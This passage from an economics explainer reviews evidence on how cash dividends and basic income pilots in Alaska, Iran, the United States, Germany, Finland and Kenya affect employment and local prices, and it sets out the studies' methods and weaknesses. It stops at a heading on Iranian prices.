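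The increase among men is the best evidence from Alaska that a dividend can create jobs. The income effect should have made men slightly less likely to work, so something must have outweighed it. The most obvious explanation is extra spending in October and November. Bibler and colleagues mention that the cash may also have helped some men pay the costs of getting to work, such as transport.

Overall, each extra $1,000 reduced work by about 0.57 hours a week per adult, including adults without jobs. That is 1.9% of average hours, and the reduction lasted about five months, so it amounts to 0.8% over a year. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2019), a working paper with the same title, estimated only 0.2%. Both estimates are small, but the fourfold revision shows how much the result depends on the method of calculation.

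The study has many thousands of interviews but only 24 dividends, so its effective sample is much smaller than it looks. Anything else that tended to happen when dividends were large could account for some of the result. In 2008, for example, the $3,269 payment included a $1,200 supplement from the state's budget surplus, so its size depended partly on Alaska's economy that year. Bibler and colleagues controlled for oil prices and unemployment. They also ran the same test on every other state, none of which pays a dividend. No other state showed as large an increase in men's employment or as large a fall in women's hours, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either.

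But this design cannot measure the effect of having a dividend rather than none. If one member of a couple switches to part-time work for good because they know that money will come every October, that person works the same hours in years of large and small dividends, so the comparison finds no change. The design measures what people do when a payment arrives, while Jones and Marinescu tried to measure how a state changes when payments come every year. Both studies found shorter hours among women using different methods, which is a good reason to believe that part of the result.

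### Why another Alaskan study found a larger fall

In a 2018 study, Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that Alaska's dividend reduces work among men, single women and married women. Bibler and colleagues report Feinberg and Kuehn's estimates as between −0.10 and −0.11 for all three groups, close to the income effect measured in other rich countries.

Feinberg and Kuehn used yearly data and calculated each family's expected dividends from its size. Everyone is entitled to the same amount in a given year, so once they had allowed for differences between years, their estimate came from comparing large families with small ones. A couple with three children receives five dividends, and a couple with none receives two. But parents of three may also work less because of childcare. Bibler and colleagues think this is a serious weakness and also point out that the survey does not record who qualified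 for a dividend.

Even without these problems, the study could not have detected jobs that the dividend creates. When Alaskans spend their dividends in local shops, the shops may hire people from large and small families alike. Comparing Alaskan families with one another misses those jobs, as Jones and Marinescu point out, and measures only the income effect. Both studies may therefore be right, because each family may want to work a little less while their combined spending creates enough jobs to keep the overall employment rate roughly the same.

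### Iran's larger payment

Iran's payments are better evidence on the income effect because they were much larger than Alaska's, at 28% of a median household's income. Many Iranians, including President Hassan Rouhani, apparently believed that the payments had led the poor to work less. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested that belief in *Cash transfers and labor supply* (2018).

The two economists compared households in two ways, using surveys that followed the same households over time. They described both comparisons in *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (2018), an article for the International Growth Centre, which funds research on developing countries.

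About 30% of households did not register in time and began receiving the money three months after everyone else. During those three months, the early recipients did not reduce their hours compared with the late ones, although they should have if cash makes people work less.

This result is less informative than it appears because both groups knew that they could receive $45 a month per person from then on. They differed only by three months of payments, or about $540 for a family of four. People who plan ahead would base their decisions on all the payments they expected, which were nearly the same for both groups. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei reply that poor families could not easily borrow against future payments, so those without the cash had to keep working. This partly answers the objection, but three months is a short time in which to leave a job or cut one's hours.

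They also compared households for which the payment was a large share of income with those for which it was a small share. Everyone received the same amount, but after subtracting the rise in energy bills, it came to 44.3% of income for the poorest fifth and 3.2% for the richest. If the cash reduced work, poor households should have cut back more than rich ones. The only significant effects were increases in work among women and the self-employed. Women may have been able to pay for childcare or transport, and the self-employed may have used the money to expand their businesses.

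In a working-paper version, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei reported that young people, whose ties to the labour market were weak, were the one exception and worked less, while people in service jobs worked more hours. Someone in their early twenties who lives with their parents can more easily put off looking for work, or study for longer, when the household has more money. *Essays in Labor and Development Economics* (Mostafavi Dehzooei, 2016) covered the first two years of the payments and also found no reduction in hours or in the chance of having a job.

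The comparison of rich and poor households has a subtler weakness, because it measures the payment relative to a household's income in the year before. A driver who was out of work for half of 2010 would have a low income that year, so the payment would look very large relative to it. If he found a steady job in 2011, his longer hours would look like an effect of the payment, even if he would have found the job anyway. With enough households like his, the method could show poor people working more even if the payment had led some others to work less.

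Any fall in work may also have been small. If Iranians gave up ten cents of earnings for each extra dollar, as people in rich countries seem to, the poorest fifth would earn about 4.4% less and the richest fifth 0.3% less. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a difference of less than two hours. The Iranian results are therefore good evidence against the popular belief that the poor stopped working, but weaker evidence that the income effect was zero.

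Both of these comparisons are between Iranians, as Feinberg and Kuehn's is between Alaskans. If the payments stimulated the whole economy, or if the inflation that followed slowed it down, early and late recipients would have been affected alike. The Iranian studies therefore measure how individual households responded to a large payment, but they cannot show how paying almost everyone affected employment across the country.

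### Energy prices, wages and sanctions in Iran

The energy price rises made the payment worth less than 28% of income. Suppose a family with an income of $100 receives another $28, but the things it buys become 15% more expensive. Its $128 now buys what about $111 bought before, so the family is about 11% better off. A small change in work would then be unsurprising. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei allowed for higher energy bills but, as they describe the measure, not for the higher cost of other things that use energy, such as bus fares or food transported by lorry.

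Richer households may have lost from the reform. *Inequality and Energy Subsidies Reform* (2024) estimates that spending rose for the poorest 70% of Iranians, by as much as 30% for the poorest tenth, and fell for the richest 20%. If this is right, the gap between what rich and poor households gained was wider than Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei assumed. A large income effect should then have led the rich to work more and the poor to work less, so finding no such difference would be stronger evidence against one.

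Falling real wages make the effect of the cash harder to identify, because they can lead people to work either less or more. If a builder's pay stays the same while prices rise by a fifth, an hour of work buys a sixth less. He may work less because each hour is worth less to him, or more because his family needs the money. If the cash encouraged him to work fewer hours just as lower real pay pushed him to work longer ones, his hours might not change even though the cash had an effect. This could plausibly have happened in poor Iranian families, which had few savings to fall back on.

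National employment figures after 2011 could make Iran's cash payments look more harmful to work than they were, because sanctions reduced employment. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) estimates that Iran's output would have grown by 4% to 5% a year without sanctions, instead of 3%. It also finds that employment fell relative to other countries in the region and that many women left the labour force. The household studies found no fall in work, so this bias does not threaten their result.

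Sanctions could still distort a comparison of rich and poor households. If they mainly destroyed jobs in car factories, banks and importing firms, where pay was relatively good, better-off households would have lost work while poorer ones kept theirs. The cash would then seem to have done little harm to work among the poor, because sanctions had hit the rich harder. Comparing each household with its own past does not solve this, because it removes only the differences between households that stay the same over time.

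According to the Basic Income Earth Network, newer research examines how Iranian households behaved three years after the reform. A longer period gives people time to change jobs or finish a degree, but by then sanctions had hurt the economy and inflation had eroded much of the payment's value. If households were working as much as before, it could be because the cash never discouraged work or because the payment had become too small to affect it.

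### Payments without a tax on wages

Neither Alaska nor Iran funded its payments by taxing wages, so a tax-funded scheme might have a worse effect on work than theirs did. Suppose a government pays every worker $4,000 a year and raises the money with an extra 10% tax on pay. A worker who earns $40,000 receives $4,000 and pays $4,000, so there is no income effect. But if that worker earns $20 an hour, they now keep only $18 of it and have less reason to work an extra hour.

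Alaska's money came from investments, though the state could have spent it on something else. Jones and Marinescu found signs that Alaska spent less on education after the dividend began than the blend of states they compared it with, but that blend matched Alaska poorly. In Iran, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei argue that the higher energy prices probably made the economy more efficient, because people had been wasting cheap fuel. A government that paid a dividend out of taxes on wages would have neither advantage, and the tax would have its own effect on work in addition to the effect of the cash.

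## Effects on work in randomized cash pilots

In the largest American pilots, low-income adults mostly worked a little less when they received regular cash. Results from smaller American pilots are mixed, and in poorer countries cash has usually left work unchanged or increased it. These trials can isolate the income effect better than the studies of Alaska and Iran if enough people take part and researchers can keep track of them.

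### The OpenResearch study

OpenResearch's participants had an average household income of about $29,900 in 2019, so $1,000 a month was equal to 40% of that. All 3,000 participants first received $50 a month. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. People who were going to drop out early therefore did so before the draw, and the $50 gave the control group a reason to keep answering surveys. After two and a half years, 96% of participants were still answering them.

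These are the main results in the January 2026 revision by Vivalt and colleagues:

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants in work | 63% | −4.1 percentage points |
| Participant's working hours | 30.3 a week | −1.3 a week |
| Participant's and partner's hours combined | 40.7 a week | −2.5 a week |
| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | About $33,000 | −$1,800 |
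| Household's yearly income, without the payments | About $48,000 | −$3,200 |

Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. For each extra dollar, household income apart from the payments fell by 28 cents ($3,200 a year), including a 16-cent fall ($1,800 a year) in the participant's own income. The average household was still about $8,200 a year better off. Because these families pay little tax on their earnings, the government lost only about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid.

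The estimated fall in employment depends on the measure used. In surveys, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely than controls to have a job. In the payroll reports that employers file with state agencies, the gap was 6.6 points. Payroll reports leave out much contract and gig work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had swapped regular jobs for gigs, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign of such a switch. Their estimate combining both sources is a fall of 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 7.4. The payments therefore probably reduced employment, by an amount that could be small or fairly large.

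The fall in payroll employment also grew, from 3.7 percentage points after a year and a half to 7.0 in the eleventh quarter, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research that rates the trial's evidence as high quality. Recipients looked harder for work near the end, and the employment gap narrowed after the payments stopped.

The estimates of lost income are less settled. Pathways to Work used a 2025 version of the study, in which recipients earned $826 less than controls in the sixth quarter and $1,141 less in the eleventh. Even the smaller figure comes to about $3,300 a year, while the loss in the payroll records is $1,700 a year in the 2026 revision, with a wide margin of error. Participants reported a fall of $4,300 in household income when asked for a single total. Vivalt and colleagues reduced this to $3,200 because participants' single totals for their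 own income had overstated the loss. Without that adjustment, the estimated loss in household income is 38 cents per dollar transferred instead of 28.

Partners seem to have cut their work hours nearly three times as much as participants did. Partners' work fell by 1.2 hours a week when averaged over all participants, but only about a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, which implies a cut of about 3.6 hours per partner. That would fit the pattern among married women in Alaska, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

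Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in 35 measures of job quality, although supporters of cash payments often hope that the security will help people find better jobs. Average wages were 13 cents an hour lower, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more likely than controls to apply for a job but sent fewer applications, and their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. They were more interested in starting a business but did not clearly start more businesses. Participants in their twenties reduced work the most, and some may have returned to education, though the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

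Recipients who work less choose to, so it is not a loss to them. The reduction in work matters to a government because a dividend that shrinks the economy is harder to finance, and because many voters object to paying for other people's free time.

### Why thirty American trials disagree

In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), Corinth and Mayhew, economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. They found published results on individuals for 52 of the pilots. Thirty of those were randomized trials with results on employment.

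The average effect in the thirty trials was a rise of 0.8 points in the share of people in work, but the results ranged from −18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to +20 in Denver. In the four trials with more than 500 recipients, the average was −3.2. The four are OpenResearch (−4.1), Compton (−5), Los Angeles (−4) and Chelsea, Massachusetts (+0.2). Calculations from Corinth and Mayhew's list show how much depends on the way one averages:

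| Trials | Recipients | Average effect on the share in work |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, counting each trial equally | About 10,800 | +0.8 points |
| The 26 smaller trials | About 4,800 | +1.4 points |
| The four largest trials | About 6,000 | −3.2 points |
| All 30, counting each recipient equally | About 10,800 | −0.4 points |

Small trials give erratic results. The typical trial had about 150 recipients and 175 controls, roughly half of them in work. On average, 37% of participants had dropped out or stopped answering by the end, which would leave about 95 recipients and 110 controls. If cash lowered employment by 3 percentage points, most trials of this size would give estimates between −17 and +11 points because of chance, and about a third would show an increase.

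Over many trials, random variation should average out. The smaller and larger trials differ by 4.6 points, and given how widely the results vary, chance would produce a gap that big only about one time in twenty. Small samples probably do not explain the whole gap.

Attrition can push a whole set of results in one direction. In a hypothetical trial, 50 of 100 recipients and 53 of 100 controls have jobs, so the true effect is −3 points. Then 37 people in each group stop answering. Among the controls, 33 of the remaining 63 have jobs, or 52.4%. If recipients without jobs are more likely to stop answering, so that 22 of them leave along with 15 who work, then 35 of the remaining 63 recipients have jobs, or 55.6%. The trial would show a gain of about 3 points, even though cash had reduced employment by 3.

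Nobody knows whether the missing people followed this pattern, and the opposite pattern would make the payments look worse than they were. The best clue comes from OpenResearch, whose surveys showed a smaller fall in employment than its payroll records did. Nearly all the small pilots relied on surveys alone. Corinth and Mayhew also note that some pilots counted unpaid care at home as employment. Of the 122 pilots, 70 have published no results, so the average could be too high if organizers were slower to publish disappointing ones.

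The larger trials also have weaknesses. Los Angeles had more than half of the recipients in the four largest trials, but it lost 55% of its sample. The average also depends heavily on the cut-off at 500 recipients. Denver had 402 recipients, while a trial in Newark, New Jersey, and a study of new mothers in four cities had 400 each. Adding these three trials to the largest four changes the average from −3.2 to +0.9, entirely because of Denver's implausibly large gain of 20 points. The best reason to believe that work fell is therefore the quality of the OpenResearch study, not the average of the four largest trials.

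### The case that cash strengthens employment

The Economic Security Project reviewed more than 40 American pilots in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and concluded that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for guaranteed income and funded two of the early pilots. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the pilots with relevant findings.

Many of its examples compare the same people before and after. In Seattle, the share of participants who were working rose from 37% to 66%, and in Saint Paul, Minnesota, it rose from 49% to 63%. Neither pilot is among the thirty randomized trials on Corinth and Mayhew's list. People often sign up for cash pilots when they are between jobs, and many would have found work without the payments, especially as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

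OpenResearch's pilot shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. About 58% of participants had jobs at the start, and about 72% of recipients had jobs in the follow-up surveys. This 14-point gain is not evidence that the cash raised employment, because 74% of the control group, which received only $50 a month, also had jobs by then.

The Economic Security Project's memo cites pilots in Tacoma, Columbia, Shreveport, Paterson, Louisville and Durham for benefits such as steadier incomes, training and time with children. Corinth and Mayhew list lower employment among recipients in all six, by 2 to 10 percentage points. Each trial had only about 100 to 150 recipients, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the trials provides evidence that cash increased employment. In Ithaca, New York, full-time work among recipients rose by 10 percentage points, while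 the trial found no effect on overall employment. Both could be true if part-time workers moved to full-time jobs.

The Economic Security Project also reports that people who cut their hours, often by giving up a second or third job, usually spent the time on their children. This was surely true of some parents in the pilots, but in the OpenResearch study most of the fall in work came from people leaving their main job, and time spent on childcare hardly changed.

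Some of the memo's evidence is stronger, such as the pilot in Arlington, Virginia, which had a control group. Recipients' median monthly income from work rose by 36%, compared with 9% for the control group. Cash could plausibly help people who must pay for a car repair or a nursery place before they can take a job. Corinth and Mayhew list gains of this kind in Arlington, Cambridge, Oakland and Rochester. The trials are too small to show whether these cities had something in common that made cash more effective.

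The Economic Security Project is right that cash does not lead large numbers of recipients to stop working. Its broader claim that cash raises employment did not hold in the one large American trial with both payroll records and very little attrition.

### Germany and Finland

The OpenResearch result may not hold in other rich countries. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a German trial that paid €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. The study used official records as well as surveys, and found no effect on whether people had jobs or on how often they left or found one. Recipients shifted slightly towards part-time work, which could be chance. If the shift is real, the government would lose revenue equal to about 7.5% of the money paid out. Slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education.

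The German payment was about as large as OpenResearch's and lasted as long, so neither size nor duration explains the difference in results. One possible reason is that German workers find it easier to reduce their hours. Many low-paid American jobs offer little choice of hours, and 44% of the OpenResearch participants who had jobs wanted to work more or fewer hours. Someone who would like to work four days a week but can only choose between five and none may quit. The German trial also had only about 120 recipients, so it could have missed a fall of a few percentage points.

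In 2017 and 2018 Finland's government paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who kept the money if they found work. The payment mostly replaced unemployment benefits of about the same size, so recipients were not much richer. But they had more to gain from a job, because an ordinary benefit would have shrunk once they started earning. The evaluators found no effect on work in the first year. In the second, recipients worked about six more days than the control group, but a new law had by then tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, so the difference may not be due to the payment alone. The trial is better evidence on the effect of removing a penalty for working than on the income effect of a dividend.

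### Kenya's twelve-year payments

The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised some villages monthly payments for twelve years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) covers 295 villages divided at random into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult would receive $0.75 a day for twelve years. In 80, adults received the same amount for two years, and in 71 they received about $500 at once, roughly the total of the two-year payments. The other 100 villages received nothing. The trial comes closer than the American pilots to paying a whole community because GiveDirectly paid every adult separately.

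After about two years, adults in the three paid groups had received similar amounts, but only those in the twelve-year group expected more payments. Total hours of work had not fallen in any group. In the twelve-year villages, people did less paid work on other people's farms and slightly more in their own businesses. The number of businesses rose by 14%, and their revenue after costs, not counting the family's own labour as a cost, rose by 52%. Most of the growth was in shops. Wages also rose, and workers from outside the villages seem to have filled the farm jobs that residents left.

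The lump sum produced at least as much new business as the long-term payments, with 20% more enterprises than in villages that received no payments. The two-year payments produced only about 5% more, which could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a business needs a large investment before it earns anything, and poor households can neither borrow much nor save easily. In one version, opening the business costs $2,900. A household with a $3,000 lump sum can pay for it immediately, and a household with long-term payments saves up and opens later. A household with short-term payments does not invest, because its extra income would end soon after it had saved enough. When the researchers halved the cost in the model, all three households invested.

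Other results from poor countries are similar. A study that combined 115 papers on 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries found that cash increased work on average, according to the summary reproduced in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that in later surveys during the pandemic, the long-term payments had the most durable effects and helped households get income from more sources.

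The results from Kenya are a poor guide to how a dividend would affect work in a rich country. A Kenyan farmer who would earn more by running a shop may lack only the money for stock. In the OpenResearch study, few US recipients of $1,000 a month started a business. The Kenyan pilot does show that the promise of future money can change how people earn a living, even when their total hours stay the same.

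### The response per dollar

The pilots paid much more than Alaska does, so the table divides each effect by the total paid to a household in a year to make the effects easier to compare. That total usually went to one adult in the pilots, while for Alaska it is the average family's combined dividends.

| Study | Yearly payment to the household | Effect on the share in work | Effect per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
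| OpenResearch | $11,400 more than controls | −4.1 points | −0.36 points |
| Los Angeles | $12,000 | −4 points | −0.33 points |
| Compton | About $6,000 | −5 points | −0.83 points |
| Chelsea | $4,800, at a yearly rate | +0.2 points | +0.04 points |
| New mothers in four cities | About $3,800 more than controls | −1 point | −0.27 points |
| Alaska (Jones and Marinescu) | About $3,900 | +0.1 points (−3.0 to +3.3) | +0.03 points (−0.8 to +0.8) |

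Alaska's result is compatible with nearly all the pilots. At the rate found in OpenResearch's pilot, the dividend would lower employment by 1.4 percentage points, but the jobs created by spending would offset 1.0 point of that, by Jones and Marinescu's estimate. The net fall of 0.4 points, or four in every 1,000 adults, is too small to detect by comparing one state with a weighted average of others.

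Bibler and colleagues' estimate implies that when a family of four with two adults receives an extra $4,000, each adult works 0.57 fewer hours a week for five months. That is about 25 hours in total, worth roughly $500 at $20 an hour. The family therefore gives up about 12 cents for each extra dollar, less than half of OpenResearch's 28 cents. The rise in men's employment after large dividends probably explains part of the difference, since a pilot with scattered recipients could not produce it. Based on the earlier version of the paper, the Alaskan figure would be about 3 cents.

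The results from Iran are harder to reconcile with the American pilots. In OpenResearch's pilot, income rose by 40% and employment fell by about 7%, or 1.8% for each 10% of extra income. At that rate, Iran's payment would have lowered employment by 8% among the poorest fifth, for whom it was worth about 44% of income after higher energy bills, and by less than 1% among the richest. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no such difference between rich and poor. Their method has weaknesses, but the result resembles those from Kenya and other poorer countries, where extra cash seems to help people work as often as it lets them work less. The results from Iran and OpenResearch may therefore differ mainly because Iran's recipients were poorer and found it harder to borrow, rather than because Iran paid everyone.

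Payment size alone does not explain the remaining differences between trials. Corinth and Mayhew found that employment did not tend to fall more in trials with larger payments relative to income, though with so many small trials a real tendency could be hard to detect. Compton's effect per dollar was more than twice OpenResearch's, even though its payments were about half as large.

A permanent payment could affect work more than a temporary one, though its effect need not be much larger in the first few years. Recipients of the three-year payment saved almost nothing and treated the money as ordinary income. In the standard economic model, people instead spread a temporary windfall over the rest of their lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that recipients following this model would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 more a month. If they had, a permanent $1,000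 a month would have roughly ten times the effect of the three-year payment.

Cash payments might reduce work more over a longer period. In OpenResearch's study, the fall in payroll employment nearly doubled between the sixth and eleventh quarters, and recipients looked harder for work as the last payment approached. A permanent dividend would have no such deadline, so the study's three-year average probably understates the long-run effect on similar people. However, paying new mothers $333 a month for about six years had no significant effect on their employment, and Alaska's employment rate has not visibly fallen behind after decades of dividends. Both results are evidence against a very large effect, though the payments were about a third of the size of OpenResearch's.

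The OpenResearch participants were all aged 21 to 40, and those in their thirties changed their work very little, so a dividend for all adults might reduce employment by less than 4 percentage points for the same payment. The loss of earnings could still be larger, because participants who started above the poverty line gave up more income than those below it. Corinth and Mayhew also cite a study of American lottery winners who earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar. If a well-paid engineer and a cashier both retire a year early, employment falls by the same amount for each, but the engineer's retirement reduces output and tax revenue much more.

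The OpenResearch results capture little of the effect of extra local demand, because the 1,000 recipients were spread over nineteen counties. The Economic Security Project reports that a larger pilot in Cook County, which includes Chicago, added $5.4 million a year in local spending and supported 60 jobs. That is about 1.1 jobs per $100,000, compared with the 1.9 that Jones and Marinescu assumed for Alaska. Replacing people who stop working would be harder if a whole country received payments. Kenyan farmers could replace workers who left by hiring from nearby villages that received no payments, but a country that pays everyone could find replacements only among its own unemployed or abroad.

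## Effects on prices

Economists have tested large cash payments in villages in several poorer countries. Prices there barely rose, except for some goods that are hard to store or bring in from elsewhere. Iran's prices rose by about a fifth in the first year of its payments and faster after that, but the payments were probably a minor cause. Alaska has paid its dividend for much longer, but there is little evidence on how it has affected prices.

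### When a payment raises prices

Suppose a town's only bakery sells 1,000 loaves a week at $2 each, and a new payment leads residents to spend $2,200 a week on bread instead of $2,000. If the oven sits cold every afternoon, the baker can make 100 more loaves at the same cost and keep the price at $2. If the oven already runs all day, the extra $200 can only push the price up to $2.20, and residents pay 10% more for the bread they had before. As a rough rule:

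Rise in prices ≈ growth in spending − growth in the quantity sold

Prices rise by 10 − 10 = 0% with the half-idle oven and by 10 − 0 = 10% with the busy one. Trade with other places limits the rise. If a bakery in the next town can deliver loaves for $2.05, the local baker cannot charge much more than that, even with a busy oven.

A payment also raises demand more when the money comes from outside the economy, as most of Alaska's does, than when residents fund it themselves. Residents mainly funded Iran's payment, but the central bank created part of the money.

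A payment that starts and then stays the same size should raise prices once. Inflation, a continuing rise in prices, requires something that keeps growing, such as a payment that increases every year or a money supply that the government keeps expanding to fund the payment.

Allen and Gentilini (2025), in *Cash Transfers and Inflation*, reviewed 12 studies from developing countries and found that cash transfers had very small effects on prices on average. Prices rose noticeably only when a payment greatly increased demand for a product in a market and sellers could not easily supply more of it.

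### Kenya's 653 villages

The largest village experiment on this question was in rural Kenya, where GiveDirectly, the charity that made the twelve-year payments, gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) compares 328 villages where poor households received the money with 325 where they did not. The payments came to more than 15% of local output.

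Surveyors recorded the prices of 40 foods and 30 other products in local markets every month. According to Allen and Gentilini's review, prices rose by 0.10% on average, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.22%. Egger and colleagues also estimated that each dollar paid out raised local output by about $2.50. Households that received nothing consumed more too.

A multiplier of 2.5 is possible because people spend the same dollar several times. If a family spends $1 at a shop, the shopkeeper spends 60 cents of it on a local carpenter, the carpenter spends 36 cents on a neighbour's maize, and so on, total spending approaches $1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2.50. But output rises at each step only if the seller can supply more. If the shopkeeper and the carpenter were already working at full capacity, the extra spending would raise their prices instead.

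Several of the same economists later argued in *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) that Kenyan villages have plenty of spare capacity, partly because businesses cannot buy some inputs in small amounts. A grain mill needs a machine and someone to run it whether it gets five customers a day or fifteen, so the owner can serve ten more people at little extra cost. Walker and colleagues expect a smaller multiplier in cities, where fewer businesses are half idle.

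The estimate of the price effect was raised to 1.3% because the first estimate probably missed part of it. Villages in the trial share markets, so cash given in one can raise prices in the next. *Wasserstein Causal Forests for Distribution-Valued Outcomes* (2026), a later reanalysis of the data, makes the same point. If prices rose by 1.3% in places that received a lot of cash and by 1.2% in places that received little, comparing them would show an effect of only 0.1 percentage points.

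The revised figure is 13 times the original but still small. A family that received nothing and spent $1,000 a year would pay $13 more for the same goods. Egger and colleagues disclose that one of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board, so it matters that researchers with no such connection have found similar results in other countries.

### Eggs, midwives and remote shops

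J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico* summarises a trial that the Mexican government ran in 208 southern villages between 2003 and 2005. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) compared villages that received boxes of food by lorry, cash of the same value, or nothing. Both kinds of help increased demand for food, but the boxes also increased supply, and prices were significantly lower in the villages that received them than in those that received cash.

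Cash did not significantly raise food prices overall. But the price effects were much larger in the less developed villages, and Cunha and colleagues attribute this to weaker links with the outside economy and less competition between shops. An earlier version of the study estimated that cash raised prices by 6.2% in the more remote villages.

Allen and Gentilini's review includes two other programmes that affected some foods and not others:

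| Programme | Size of the payments | Average effect on prices | Where prices rose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, one-off cash | Over 15% of local output | +0.1%, or +1.3% in the revised estimate | Food in the most remote markets |
| Mexico, cash or food boxes | 7% of community income | No significant change from cash | Remote villages with few shops |
| Mexico, Progresa (cash with conditions) | Probably under 20% of community income | No rise for most of 36 foods | Onions, lemons, eggs and coffee |
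| Philippines, cash with conditions | 15% of community income | No significant change for rice, sugar or eggs | Eggs, by 6% where over 65% of households qualified |

Eggs break easily and spoil quickly, so traders seldom move them far, and farmers need time to raise more hens. Rice and sugar are easy to store and transport, and their prices did not rise even where most families received cash. In those Philippine communities, stunting among children whose families did not qualify for the cash rose by 11 percentage points, probably because their parents were paying more for eggs out of the same income.

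A dividend for all residents would include such families, but it would put cash in every household, as in the Philippine communities where egg prices rose. Prices of services can rise too. A programme in Indonesia paid pregnant women on condition that a doctor or midwife delivered their babies, and midwives' fees rose by 10% because a country cannot train more midwives in a few months.

Only two of the 12 studies covered a whole country. In South Africa, where social payments came to 3.5% of national output, researchers found no significant effect on overall inflation. Brazil's emergency payments during the pandemic were larger and also seem to have had little effect, but the pandemic had closed many businesses, so Brazil had unusual room to increase output. Neither result is a good guide to how a large payment would affect prices in an economy near full employment.

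### Alaska

Alaska's only official consumer price index covers just Anchorage and the neighbouring Matanuska-Susitna Borough, according to the Alaska Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI)*. The index excludes remote villages with a single shop, where a payment might raise prices most.

The main study is Jones and Marinescu (2022), *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation*, which uses the same synthetic control method as their work on employment. It compares Alaska with a blend of 56% Minnesota, 35% Maryland and 9% Colorado. From 1982 to 2015, Alaska's inflation averaged 0.2 percentage points a year higher than the blend's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +1.0. Over thirty years, an effect within that range could leave Alaska's prices between 14% lower and 35% higher.

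The blend also fitted Alaska badly before the dividend began, with a worse match than 97% of the placebo tests. American inflation was very high around 1980 and then fell quickly, and Alaska's followed a different path from other states'. Even with a better match, this method could not have detected a lasting 3% rise in prices when the dividend began, because that would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to average inflation over the whole period.

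Jones and Marinescu also compared price levels from 1982 to 1986. On an index set to 100 in 1981, Alaska's prices averaged 4.5 points above those of its blend, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.9. This is the best evidence that the dividend raised prices, but the dividend is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Payments over those years averaged about $535 a person, or roughly 3% of the state's 1981 income per person. Even if residents had spent every dollar in Alaska and sellers had not increased supply, prices would have risen by about 3% before any further rounds of spending.

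The pattern across products also doesn't fit the dividend as the cause. Extra spending in Alaska should raise the price of a haircut more than the price of a television, because shops buy televisions on a national market. But the gap was larger for products that sellers can trade across state lines (5.7 points) than for the rest (3.3 points). Both estimates are rough, but together they suggest that something other than the dividend was raising Alaska's prices, or that the blend was a poor comparison.

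*The Price Effects of Universal Basic Income* (Broshy 2020), an undergraduate thesis, covers the same years but uses a different comparison group and has a different result. It compares Anchorage with a weighted blend drawn from 11 other cities. After the first dividend, the price index averaged 103.5 in Anchorage and 103.4 in the blend. But Portland, Oregon, made up 94% of the blend, so anything unusual that happened to prices there would distort the result.

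Prices might also jump briefly when the dividend arrives each autumn, but they can stay flat or even fall while sales rise sharply. Shops know the date months ahead, so they can order extra stock and compete for the money with discounts. Feidt (2011), in *Alaska's permanent fund dividend likely to boost sales*, reported that retailers expected October sales to rise and started advertising in late September, with the biggest promotions at car dealers and furniture stores.

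The official figures show no obvious jump in prices. Anchorage prices fell by 1.2% in the two months to October 2019, partly because used cars became cheaper, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index, Alaska area* (2019). They rose by 0.2% in the same two months of 2023, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2023) linked to housing costs. Two autumns are too few to test for an effect, and a rise lasting a week or two would not show up in two-month figures. There is no figure for October 2025 because the federal government had shut down.

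Research on American food assistance is a little more informative about sudden increases in spending. Nevada gives all recipients their benefits on the same day, and Jones and Marinescu report that in the week of payment, customers at one supermarket chain there bought 32% more and prices were 3% higher. A study with nationwide data found no significant effect on prices.

The closest evidence for Alaska's remote villages comes from a recent working paper that links larger child benefits to higher food prices in northern Canada. Its explanation is that shops with little or no competition raise prices to capture some of the money. The same could happen in an Alaskan village with one shop, but none of these studies measured it.

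### Why prices rose in Iran

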